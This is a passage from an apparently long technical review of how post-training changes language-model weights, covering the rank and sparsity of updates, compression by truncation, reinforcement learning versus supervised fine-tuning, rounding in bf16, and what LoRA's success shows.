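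On Qwen, the updates from training on instructions (SFT), Wikipedia and code have almost the same stable rank, and the small differences could be chance. On SmolLM2 the differences are real, because repeating each run with new data and a new random seed changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003. But the stable rank for SFT falls between those for Wikipedia and code, so it doesn't distinguish SFT from ordinary language-model training.

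Because code files are long, the code runs took fewer than half as many training steps as SFT. Altaf therefore repeated them with about the same number of steps as SFT, using more than twice as much code. This moved the code updates further from the SFT updates, so the amount of training also affects the shape.

DPO gave a similar result. The run with half of its preferences swapped learned no preference, but its update had nearly the same stable rank as the real one. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, measuring their overlap on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. The real DPO update had an overlap of 0.27 with the swapped one and 0.28 with a second real DPO run. Most of what DPO did to the weights in this experiment seems unrelated to which answers people preferred.

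This result is strong but narrow. Altaf tested DPO on one small model, which learned the preferences only modestly, and the swapped run shared half of its pairs with the real one. A longer run might leave a clearer trace of the preferences.

Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update in both models, with 9 percent of the energy in a single direction on Qwen and 21 percent on SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text except how often each word occurs. Altaf checked whether the strongest directions push the model towards common words, and found that they partly do in the later layers. But the same was true of the SFT and code updates, so this does not explain why scrambled text stands out. The result still shows that a low stable rank can't be taken as a sign of precise, well-targeted learning.

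The weight difference between two unrelated models can also be concentrated in a few directions. With the wrong OLMo 2 base model, the stable rank was 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the right one. A stable rank below that of noise therefore shows only that training was involved somewhere.

The training data affects which directions the weights move in, even when it barely affects how concentrated the movement is. On SmolLM2, the update directions of two SFT runs with different data samples had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for runs on different kinds of data and 0.02 for random directions. Altaf did not investigate what these directions do.

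### Rotations of the whole matrix

Another approach is to decompose the full weight matrices before and after post-training, instead of the difference between them. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) does this for base models, instruct models, and reasoning models trained on long worked solutions from a stronger model. Its main example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along with the instruct version and a reasoning version from DeepSeek.

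They report that post-training multiplied nearly all the large singular values within a matrix by about the same factor. It also applied nearly the same rotation to the input directions as to the output directions.

To find out which change matters more, He and Cao replaced the post-trained models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruct model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, rose from 85.1 to 85.6 percent, while its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 30.4 to 26.0 percent. They then restored the base model's directions on only one side of each attention matrix, and the models wrote gibberish and scored zero on every test. Rotating the restored side to match the other brought the instruct model's GSM8K score back to 84.5 percent.

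He and Cao conclude that coordinated rotations are the core of post-training, but any sufficiently small update would probably produce them. Suppose two directions in W have strengths of 5.00 and 5.01. Because these strengths are so close, even a tiny update can rotate the directions a long way into each other. But if the matrix as a whole has barely changed, the input and output directions have to rotate together.

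The natural control would be a random update of the same size. He and Cao's main comparison was instead with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is very far from its mathematics specialist, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of a small change. The gibberish output shows that each input direction has to stay paired with the right output direction, but that would also be true after a random rotation.

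He and Cao's description fits the long tail in ΔW. If post-training only multiplied a full-rank W by 1.01, the update would be 0.01W, which also has full rank. Slightly rotating most of a matrix's directions would generally produce a full-rank update too. Their results cover only supervised post-training, not reinforcement learning.

### How much of the update does the assistant need?

The weak directions could hold most of the energy and still do nothing useful. Researchers have removed them and tested what remains, usually because they wanted to store many fine-tuned models in less space. The standard method, truncation, keeps the k strongest directions of each update and deletes the rest. Researchers then use the base model plus the truncated update in place of the fine-tuned model.

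RoBERTa-Large's weight matrices have at least 1,024 rows and columns, but Ryu and colleagues found that a small fraction of the update's directions was enough for most of the performance. The fully fine-tuned models averaged 89.4 on GLUE. Keeping 8 directions per matrix gave 86.2, 64 gave 88.5, and 256 gave 89.1. With 8 directions, scores fell most on the two tasks with by far the longest training, by about six points each. Ryu and colleagues suggest that longer training made larger updates, which were harder to compress. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues' finding that the energy rank rises as training continues.

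Ryu and colleagues also compressed Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on about 15,000 instructions. With storage equivalent to four directions per matrix, each at reduced precision, the compressed model averaged 60.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.3 for the uncompressed Dolly and 58.1 for its base model. The researchers think compression restored some of the base model's general ability while preserving the ability to follow instructions. But they illustrate the claim about instruction-following with an example answer, and the base model already did nearly as well on the eight tests, so the scores might not have shown a loss of that ability.

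Models that learn more from fine-tuning provide a harder test. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compressed the updates of four 7-billion-parameter models, specialised for mathematics, code, chat and images, to one sixteenth of their size. Low-rank truncation to this size leaves 128 directions in a square matrix with 4,096 columns. BitDelta, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead keeps only the sign of every entry and one scale per matrix, without trying to reduce the rank. Ping and colleagues' method keeps a few strong directions at high precision and many weaker ones at low precision.

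| Update | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.0 | 38.4 | – |
| Truncated | 43.2 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| BitDelta | 45.6 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| Mixed precision | 53.6 | 67.1 | 53.2 |
| Complete | 55.2 | 70.7 | 53.5 |

On the six tests for which Ping and colleagues give base-model scores, the truncated updates kept between 57 and 84 percent of the improvement while using only about 3 percent of the directions in a square matrix. That is a lot for so few directions, but the loss is still substantial. Individual scores are also noisy. On TruthfulQA, the mixed-precision version of the chat model scored 47.0, while the uncompressed model scored 44.6.

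The weaker directions clearly contribute to performance. Ping and colleagues tried several ways of spending the same storage on the mathematics model, trading precision against the number of directions:

| Bits per number | Directions kept in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | about 683 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 45.6 |

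Storing 683 directions at low precision worked much better than storing 128 at high precision, so the directions after the first 128 must carry useful information. The mixed-precision version kept only about 1,000 of the 4,096 directions in such a matrix and came within two points of the complete update, so the other three quarters seem to matter little for this test.

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Optimal Singular Damage*, found the same trade-off in another form. They kept more directions than plain truncation could in the same storage, and made room by deleting the least important numbers within those directions. In RoBERTa-Large and OPT-1.3b, this usually beat plain truncation on average across eight datasets. The advantage was greatest when storage was tightest, where plain truncation should have done best if the update were truly low-rank.

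Altaf tested the tail of the weight update, ΔW, in a more recent assistant, the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B. Wu and colleagues had proposed an edit that keeps the strongest directions of ΔW, as many as its effective rank, and shrinks the rest. This model's effective rank is so high that the edit leaves 83 percent of the directions, with 98.9 percent of the energy, at full strength. When Altaf deleted the remaining directions, the score on 300 GSM8K problems went from 63.4 to 63.9 percent, a difference well within chance. Wu and colleagues had reported that their milder edit raised the model's GPQA score by five points, but Altaf measured a change of less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three.

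Altaf then used stable rank to decide how many directions to keep, on average about an eighth of them. This deleted 59 percent of the energy, but the GSM8K score fell by only 4.2 points. However, the base model can solve 59.5 percent of GSM8K problems when its prompt includes eight worked examples, so the test may depend only a little on what post-training added. The mathematics model that Ping and colleagues compressed started from 11 percent, so it is a better test of how much of a learned ability survives.

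### The sense in which "low-rank" is true

A weight update can be low-rank in the sense that a small set of directions reproduces most of its measured effect. This seems to be true after short fine-tuning on easy tasks, but only roughly true for models that have learned a lot of mathematics or programming. The number of directions needed depends on the model, the training and the test, so no single rank describes post-training in general.

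Post-training changes the other directions too. Real updates, unlike their truncated versions, alter the output for nearly every input, if only slightly. The compression experiments show that deleting many of these slight changes does little harm to average scores in mathematics, programming and conversation, but they do not test whether any of the changes can alter the model's knowledge of a particular fact.

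## Why are the updates small, and does reinforcement learning differ from supervised fine-tuning?

Post-training updates are small largely because developers train with small steps and take fairly few of them. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually takes smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning, and this alone could explain much of the difference between their weight updates. RL also tends to damage a model's other abilities less, apparently because the model trains on its own answers.

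### How far the optimiser can move a weight

Developers train nearly all language models with an algorithm called Adam or a close variant. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how quickly the training objective changes as that weight changes. Adam keeps a running average m of the weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it changes the weight by

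```
step = learning rate × m / √v
```

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would not change the step, because m and √v would both grow 1,000-fold. If a weight's gradient never changes, m / √v has size 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate at each step.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that a step cannot exceed ten times the learning rate under Adam's default settings. The limit falls to 1.41 times the learning rate under the settings that Meta used for Llama 3 and Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. They expect the step size to stay close to the learning rate in ordinary training, but they have not measured this directly.

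Suppose a training run takes 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and a typical weight has a size of 0.02. If each step moves the weight by the learning rate in a random direction, most of the movement cancels out, and the weight ends up about √2000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00045 from where it started, or 2 percent of its size. If every step goes the same way, the weight moves by 0.02, its full size.

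This illustration does not model any real run, but its weight size is realistic. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes of 0.010 to 0.018 in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The Frobenius norm depends on the root-mean-square size, which is about 1.5 times the median if the weights follow a bell curve.

Published RL recipes use lower learning rates than the illustration. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with four weight updates in each. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their five models for 400 steps. The same calculation, again with a weight of 0.02, gives:

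| Recipe | Learning rate | Updates | Movement, random signs | Movement, constant sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 2.2% | 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues, RL | 0.000001 | 1,200 | 0.17% | 6% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, RL | 0.000003 | 400 | 0.3% | 6% |

Shiromani measured five RL runs on Olmo-3 and found that they moved the weights by 0.06 to 0.15 percent. That is much closer to the random-sign column than to the other column. The runs' recipes may differ from these two, but the comparison suggests that most of the movement in an RL run cancels out.

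SFT moved the weights of similar models by 15 to 16 percent. At the illustration's learning rate, that would take 90,000 steps if the updates to each weight had random signs, but 300 if they had a constant sign. SFT runs that move this far must therefore use higher learning rates, train for very long, or push many weights in a consistent direction. Whether the direction is consistent depends on the data, so the training recipe does not fully determine the size of the weight change.

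The learning rate and the number of steps seem to determine much of an update's size. Altaf's two DPO runs had updates of the same size, even though one of them had half its preferences swapped and learned nothing useful. We would expect this if the data mostly determined an update's direction rather than its size.

In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, however, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. RL updates are therefore small partly because developers have to keep the learning rate low for training to stay stable, which is separate from how much the model learned.

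### Many weights look unchanged after reinforcement learning

RL updates seem to be sparse as well as small, meaning that most individual weights keep their old values. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO as RL. They found that between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights were unchanged after RL, but only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged after SFT.

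The DPO stage left 81 percent of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1, and 95 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained with RL for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86 percent of its base model's weights unchanged. The changes were spread over all the layers and nearly all the matrices.

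A sparse update can have high rank. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the plain rank of the updates in four models, and it averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum. Similarly, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has full rank, though only 0.02 percent of its entries are nonzero.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that RL had changed would work as well as training all of them. After a first RL run, they repeated the training from the same start with all the other weights frozen. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. With DPO, the average score on five reasoning tests was 40.3 after the first run and 41.9 after the second. With PRIME, the score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems went from 69.8 to 72.2.

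So freezing the other weights did no visible harm. Mukherjee and colleagues also call the two models nearly identical, because 94.0 percent of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME. But most of those weights were bound to match, because they had not changed in the first run and were frozen in the second. If the DPO run was about as sparse as the released Tulu model, roughly a third of the weights that did change ended up with different values.

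With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This is weak evidence too, since the learning rate was 0.0000005. A weight would need about 40,000 random steps of that size to move by 0.0001, so at this tolerance even the untrained model might have matched almost perfectly.

It is also unclear whether the weights that RL changes are special, because RL can apparently work with many different subsets. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with RL while freezing a random quarter of the weights in its large matrices. After 500 steps, it averaged 56.9 on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.6 when all the weights could change.

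### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format. It has only 128 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, and the same number between 2 and 4 or between 1/64 and 1/32, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the number. A change smaller than about |w|/256 is usually too small to move a weight w to the next value, so rounding removes it.

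An update must be larger than about 0.00004 to change a bf16 weight of 0.01. At Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate, a typical step is 13 times smaller than that. They found that about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero at each step, but about 99 percent of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next because the updates were too small to change them.

If the training software keeps only bf16 weights, the changes lost to rounding disappear for good. Most developers also keep a 32-bit copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded bf16 weight. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bf16 needs higher learning rates to make up for the changes that rounding suppresses. The small changes therefore matter for learning, at least when there are many of them.

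Rounding also complicates the sparsity figures. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, but very small weights can change by less than that and still take a new bf16 value. With a much stricter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96 to 72 percent for one of their models and from 81 to 52 percent for another.

Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same after training. By this test, 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. The gap between the two methods is still large, but RL updates are less sparse than the earlier figures suggested.

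The earlier illustration can reproduce a gap of this kind without any difference in what the models learn. Every weight in it moves, but a stored weight of 0.02 takes a new value only if it moves by at least about 0.00006. If the total movement follows a bell curve with the random-sign distance as its typical size, about 11 percent of such weights keep their stored value after the illustration's 2,000 steps. The same calculation gives about 92 percent for Zhu and colleagues' RL recipe.

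Experiments support this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32-bit precision. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the underlying 32-bit update as nearly dense, even when 99 percent of the bf16 weights are unchanged.

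RL does not always leave more weights unchanged than SFT, either. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Timber*) reports an SFT model with 60 percent of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 47 percent. These figures use the looser tolerance, under which 77 percent of the weights in one model counted as unchanged, compared with 54 percent under Zhu and colleagues' stricter test.

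### Three explanations for where the changes go

Zhu and colleagues think rounding only makes an underlying pattern visible. They explain RL updates with three "gates": a limit on how much each step can change the model's outputs, the structure of the pretrained weights, and rounding.

The first gate concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different one probability distribution is from another. For a model's answers, it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new model. Many RL methods subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward, so that the model does not drift far from its starting point. Others have no penalty but limit how much one update can benefit from changing an answer's probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that either way, each step changes the outputs only a little. They then derive a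 limit on the weights:

```
size of ΔW in one step ≤ √(2K / μ), approximately
```

K is the KL divergence that the step produces, and μ measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. If that direction barely affects the outputs, μ is close to zero and the limit allows a large update. Zhu and colleagues do not measure μ because calculating it for a large reasoning model would take too much computation. The limit also applies to one step at a time, and in one of their runs without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

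The explicit KL penalty does not seem to cause the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without it, and 69.8 percent of the weights were unchanged with the penalty, compared with 68.8 percent without it. This doesn't rule out the implicit limit that Zhu and colleagues describe. But Adam's steps are roughly the same size regardless of the penalty, so a KL constraint probably keeps updates small mainly by making high learning rates unworkable or by causing steps to cancel out.

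The second gate is meant to explain which weights move. The principal directions of a matrix W are its strongest singular directions. In the toy matrix at the start, the direction with strength 10 is principal, and an update that changed only the 0.2 would be off-principal. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL avoids changing the principal directions because that would disturb the model's outputs too much, while SFT lacks this constraint and rotates them.

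The researchers compared base and post-trained versions of three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After RL, the strongest directions had barely rotated and the singular values were almost identical to the originals, while SFT changed both much more. The stability seen after RL also appeared in several models trained to use tools and in two trained on preferences.

A small update would produce this result even if nothing steered it. Zhu and colleagues' limits on the rotation and on the change in the singular values both shrink as ΔW gets smaller, whatever training produced it. They matched the SFT and RL versions of the 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics performance, but not on the size of their updates. Like He and Cao, they did not compare their results with those from a random update of the same size.

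Later measurements partly address this. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) cites another paper's estimate of the share of an update's size that goes into changing the singular values rather than rotating the singular directions. The share was a few percent for RL and at least 15 percent for SFT. If this is a ratio of norms, a small random update to a matrix with 1,000 to 4,000 rows would score about 2 to 3 percent, so RL updates look much like noise by this measure. The SFT share is well above that level, but update size could still explain part of the difference, because large updates change the singular values in ways that small ones do not.

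*ISO* (2026) also found mild rotations under RL, while many directions under SFT ended up nearly at right angles to the base model's direction of the same rank by strength. According to the paper, such pairings should be interpreted cautiously because directions with almost equal strengths can easily mix or swap places.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL changed these less often than expected by chance, and changed weights close to zero more often. But rounding would produce the same pattern, because a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. Principal weights are probably larger than average, so the comparison can't easily separate steering from rounding.

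Freezing some of the weights during training gives somewhat better evidence for the off-principal account. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8 after 320 steps when only the principal half of its weights could change, 55.4 when only the other half could, and 57.4 when all of them could. The order was the same after 500 steps. However, the difference between the two halves is small, and rounding may also have slowed learning in the principal half.

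Independent RL runs from the same base model also tend to change the same weights. Across five such runs, the sets of weights changed in one layer had an average overlap of about 0.58, where 1 means the sets are identical, compared with about 0.43 by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the matrices of some layers without changing the layers' outputs, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those layers.

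They see this as strong evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. The result does show that the location of the changes depends on how the weights are arranged. But we would expect the overlap to fall under almost any explanation, because the rotation also changed which entries were large or small, and the reordering moved the weights to new positions.

Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues found that the updates from two RL runs on the same base model were nearly orthogonal, which makes the resulting models hard to merge.

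### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) report that RL causes less of it than SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that sparse updates might be the reason, but this explanation is not very convincing if the sparsity comes mostly from rounding.

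Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the new model's outputs and the base model's, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. RL keeps this divergence low because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced, so training can only make the successful ones more likely. SFT trains the model to reproduce answers from another source, even ones it was very unlikely to produce.

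Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. RL might raise both correct methods in proportion, to 75 and 25 percent. SFT on examples that all use method B would raise B to 100 percent. Both models now always answer correctly, but their KL divergences from the base model are different:

```
RL:   0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.30) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.10)  =  0.92
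SFT:  1.00 × log(1.00 / 0.10)                            =  2.30
```

On this account, the source of the answers matters, not whether the algorithm counts as RL. *Retaining by Doing* reaches a similar conclusion and finds that even approximately on-policy data reduces forgetting. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies the idea to SFT by keeping the training method the same and making the examples more like the model's own answers.

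The weights show a similar pattern. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT on its own correct answers, about 90 percent of the weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own answers left only about 7 percent unchanged. Some of these comparisons use public models trained with different recipes, so learning rates may explain part of the contrast, but the type of data also seems to matter.

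### What the contrast implies for stored facts

If RL barely changes the weights and keeps the model's answers close to what they were, it probably has less opportunity than SFT to overwrite facts. The evidence on forgetting supports this, since a model that had lost many facts would tend to do worse on other tasks. But Mukherjee, Zhu and their colleagues tested mainly mathematics and reasoning, and did not compare how the models represent facts before and after training.

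Updates that avoid a matrix's principal directions, its strongest ones, would not necessarily leave facts intact, either. Those directions may mostly serve patterns that occur in nearly every text, while a fact about one small town could depend on a weak direction. In that case, these updates would be more likely to affect rare facts. Nobody in this line of work has tested which directions carry which facts.

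KL divergence is an average, so it can be low even when a single answer has changed a lot. Suppose training reduces the probability that a model answers one question correctly from 99 percent to 1 percent, in favour of a particular wrong answer. The divergence for that question is 4.5, which is very large, but averaged over 10,000 questions whose answers did not change, it adds only 0.00045. Moreover, Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence on the new task, where a question about an unrelated fact may never come up.

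Even if RL left every fact intact, the SFT that usually comes before it would still need testing, because it makes up most of the update.

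## What does the success of LoRA show?

Many developers restrict how weights can change during post-training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, limits the update of each matrix to a low rank chosen in advance, yet the resulting models often score as well as fully fine-tuned ones. This is evidence that some low-rank update is enough for many tasks. It doesn't show that post-training is low-rank by nature, because full fine-tuning can reach the same scores with a quite different update. A low-rank update can also store many new facts.

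### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

```
W' = W + (α/r) × B × A
```

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The developer picks the rank r, often between 8 and 64. An input passes through A first, which reduces it to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. Because everything has to pass through r numbers, the rank of the update is at most r. The stronger piece of the toy update has this form, with r = 1:

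```
| 0.2  0.2 |  =  | 0.2 |  ×  | 1  1 |
| 0.2  0.2 |     | 0.2 |
```

At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts only A and B. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r lets developers use roughly the same learning rate at any rank. After training, developers can either add the update to W, which stays the same size, or keep A and B in a small separate file called an adapter.

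For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the number of trainable values (usually called parameters) is:

```
full fine-tuning:   4,096 × 4,096         = 16,777,216
LoRA, rank 16:      16 × (4,096 + 4,096)  =    131,072   (0.8%)
LoRA, rank 1:       1 × (4,096 + 4,096)   =      8,192   (0.05%)
```

LoRA provides evidence about post-training through how well a model performs when its weight update is restricted to a low rank. The low rank itself is not evidence, because the developer sets it.

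### From few parameters to low rank

The idea behind LoRA came from experiments that did not measure rank. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They picked d random directions in the space of all the model's weights and trained only the distance to move along each:

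```
new weights = old weights + P × (d trainable numbers)
```

P is a fixed random projection that spreads the d numbers over all the weights. The researchers estimated the task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which the model reached 90 percent of the score it got when every weight could change.

Training just 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, to reach the threshold on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. A similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples required 774. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining went on. They interpret pretraining as learning a framework in which an average language task has a short description. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly draws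 on what the model already has.

The 90 percent threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gets 85 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task, the restricted model has to reach 76.5 percent. Always giving the more common answer scores at least 50 percent, so the restricted model needs at most about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline.

A change with few parameters also need not have low rank. Multiplying a full-rank matrix by 1 + v is a full-rank change with only one trainable number, v, whereas a rank-one update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192. The random directions Aghajanyan and colleagues used would generally produce full-rank updates to each matrix.

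Hu and colleagues therefore proposed low rank as a new hypothesis, which the earlier result inspired but did not imply. They tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by adapting two of the four attention matrices in each layer. The tasks were turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL) and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (MultiNLI).

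| Update | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8 | 89.5 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made no visible difference, although these matrices have 12,288 columns. When Hu and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64, only the strongest direction overlapped substantially, and they suggest that the others may be mostly noise from training. They compared LoRA updates with one another and LoRA's scores with those of full fine-tuning, but they did not measure the rank of the update that full fine-tuning makes. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and give the example of a task in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining.

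"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compares a rank-4 update with W, the GPT-3 query matrix it modifies. The update's norm was 6.91, or 11 percent of W's. Within the update's four input and output directions, W had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 in random directions and 21.67 in W's four strongest. The update was therefore about twenty times as large as W in the directions it changed. This looks more like amplifying something weak that was already in W than creating something new, but the norms don't show what those directions carried.

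### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The tasks in these early experiments are easy by current standards. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared the two methods on data more like that of modern post-training. The researchers tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. For SFT, they made one pass over Tulu 3, a set of instructions with answers, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. They measured loss, which is low when the model gives the training answers high probability.

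High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed those curves at first and then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind earliest. They kept learning after that, but each further example helped less. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity, and concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on most post-training datasets as long as the data don't exceed that capacity.

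LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning did, and its performance suffered more from large batches. The results depended heavily on which matrices had adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with the same number of parameters (about 0.25 billion each).

The researchers also used reinforcement learning (RL) to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on school and competition mathematics, and even rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the considerable noise of such runs. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had included material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B gave the same result. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, had already found that models trained by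 RL with LoRA were competitive with other groups' reasoning models built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. That comparison is less controlled, because the training recipes also differed in other ways.

Thinking Machines Lab had expected rank 1 to be enough in RL, from an argument about information. In the simplest RL methods, each sampled answer changes the weights by

```
(direction that makes this answer more likely) × (advantage)
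```

The advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward for other answers to the same problem. The model's own answer determines the direction, so only the advantage provides information about which answers are right. If a checker marks each answer pass or fail, it provides at most one bit of this information per answer.

```
10,000 problems × 32 answers each × 1 bit  =    320,000 bits
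rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B             ≈  3,000,000 parameters
at 2 bits per parameter                    ≈  6,000,000 bits
```

Earlier research estimated that a network can store two bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, the smallest ordinary adapter could hold almost twenty times the information in the rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million sampled answers, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could also reproduce its results.

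The one-bit limit is an upper bound, because a model that never solves a problem gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from it. The limit also applies to information about the reward, not to how much the model changes. A single bit could determine whether a model answers in English or French, which would change every word it writes.

### Equal scores from different weights

Biderman and colleagues found less favourable results for LoRA on harder material. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for programming and mathematics, either on instructions with answers or by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens. The scores below are the best reported for rank 256 and full fine-tuning. Scores for lower ranks were measured after four passes over the data.

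| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics instructions | GSM8K | – | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Python code | HumanEval | – | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | – | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |

In instruction fine-tuning, LoRA could match or nearly match full fine-tuning, but on code this took a rank of 256. In continued pretraining, no rank tested was high enough.

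Limited capacity explains the second result better than the first. Thinking Machines Lab puts the loss of typical datasets at about one bit per token, so memorising 20 billion tokens could take up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million parameters and can hold about 1.3 billion bits. The code instructions total only 73 million tokens, and a rank-16 adapter can hold about 80 million bits, which should be nearly enough to memorise them all. Yet that adapter scored 14 points below full fine-tuning. An adapter can probably fall short well before it reaches capacity, because training takes so long to fill it.

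LoRA also did less damage to abilities outside the training task. Biderman and colleagues tracked the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code instructions, the average fell to 41.4 with full fine-tuning but was 50.9 with rank-64 LoRA. In mathematics, a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning did. The researchers point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the methods have to be compared at equal skill on the trained task. In that comparison, LoRA often had the better trade-off for code, while full fine-tuning had the better one for mathematics instructions.

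In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) showed that the two methods change the weights differently even when the scores match. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, then compared each of the ten strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix with every direction in the original. If all the cosine similarities were below a set threshold, they called the new direction an intruder dimension.

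A direction can resemble none of the originals even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a direction made of equal parts of all the originals has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

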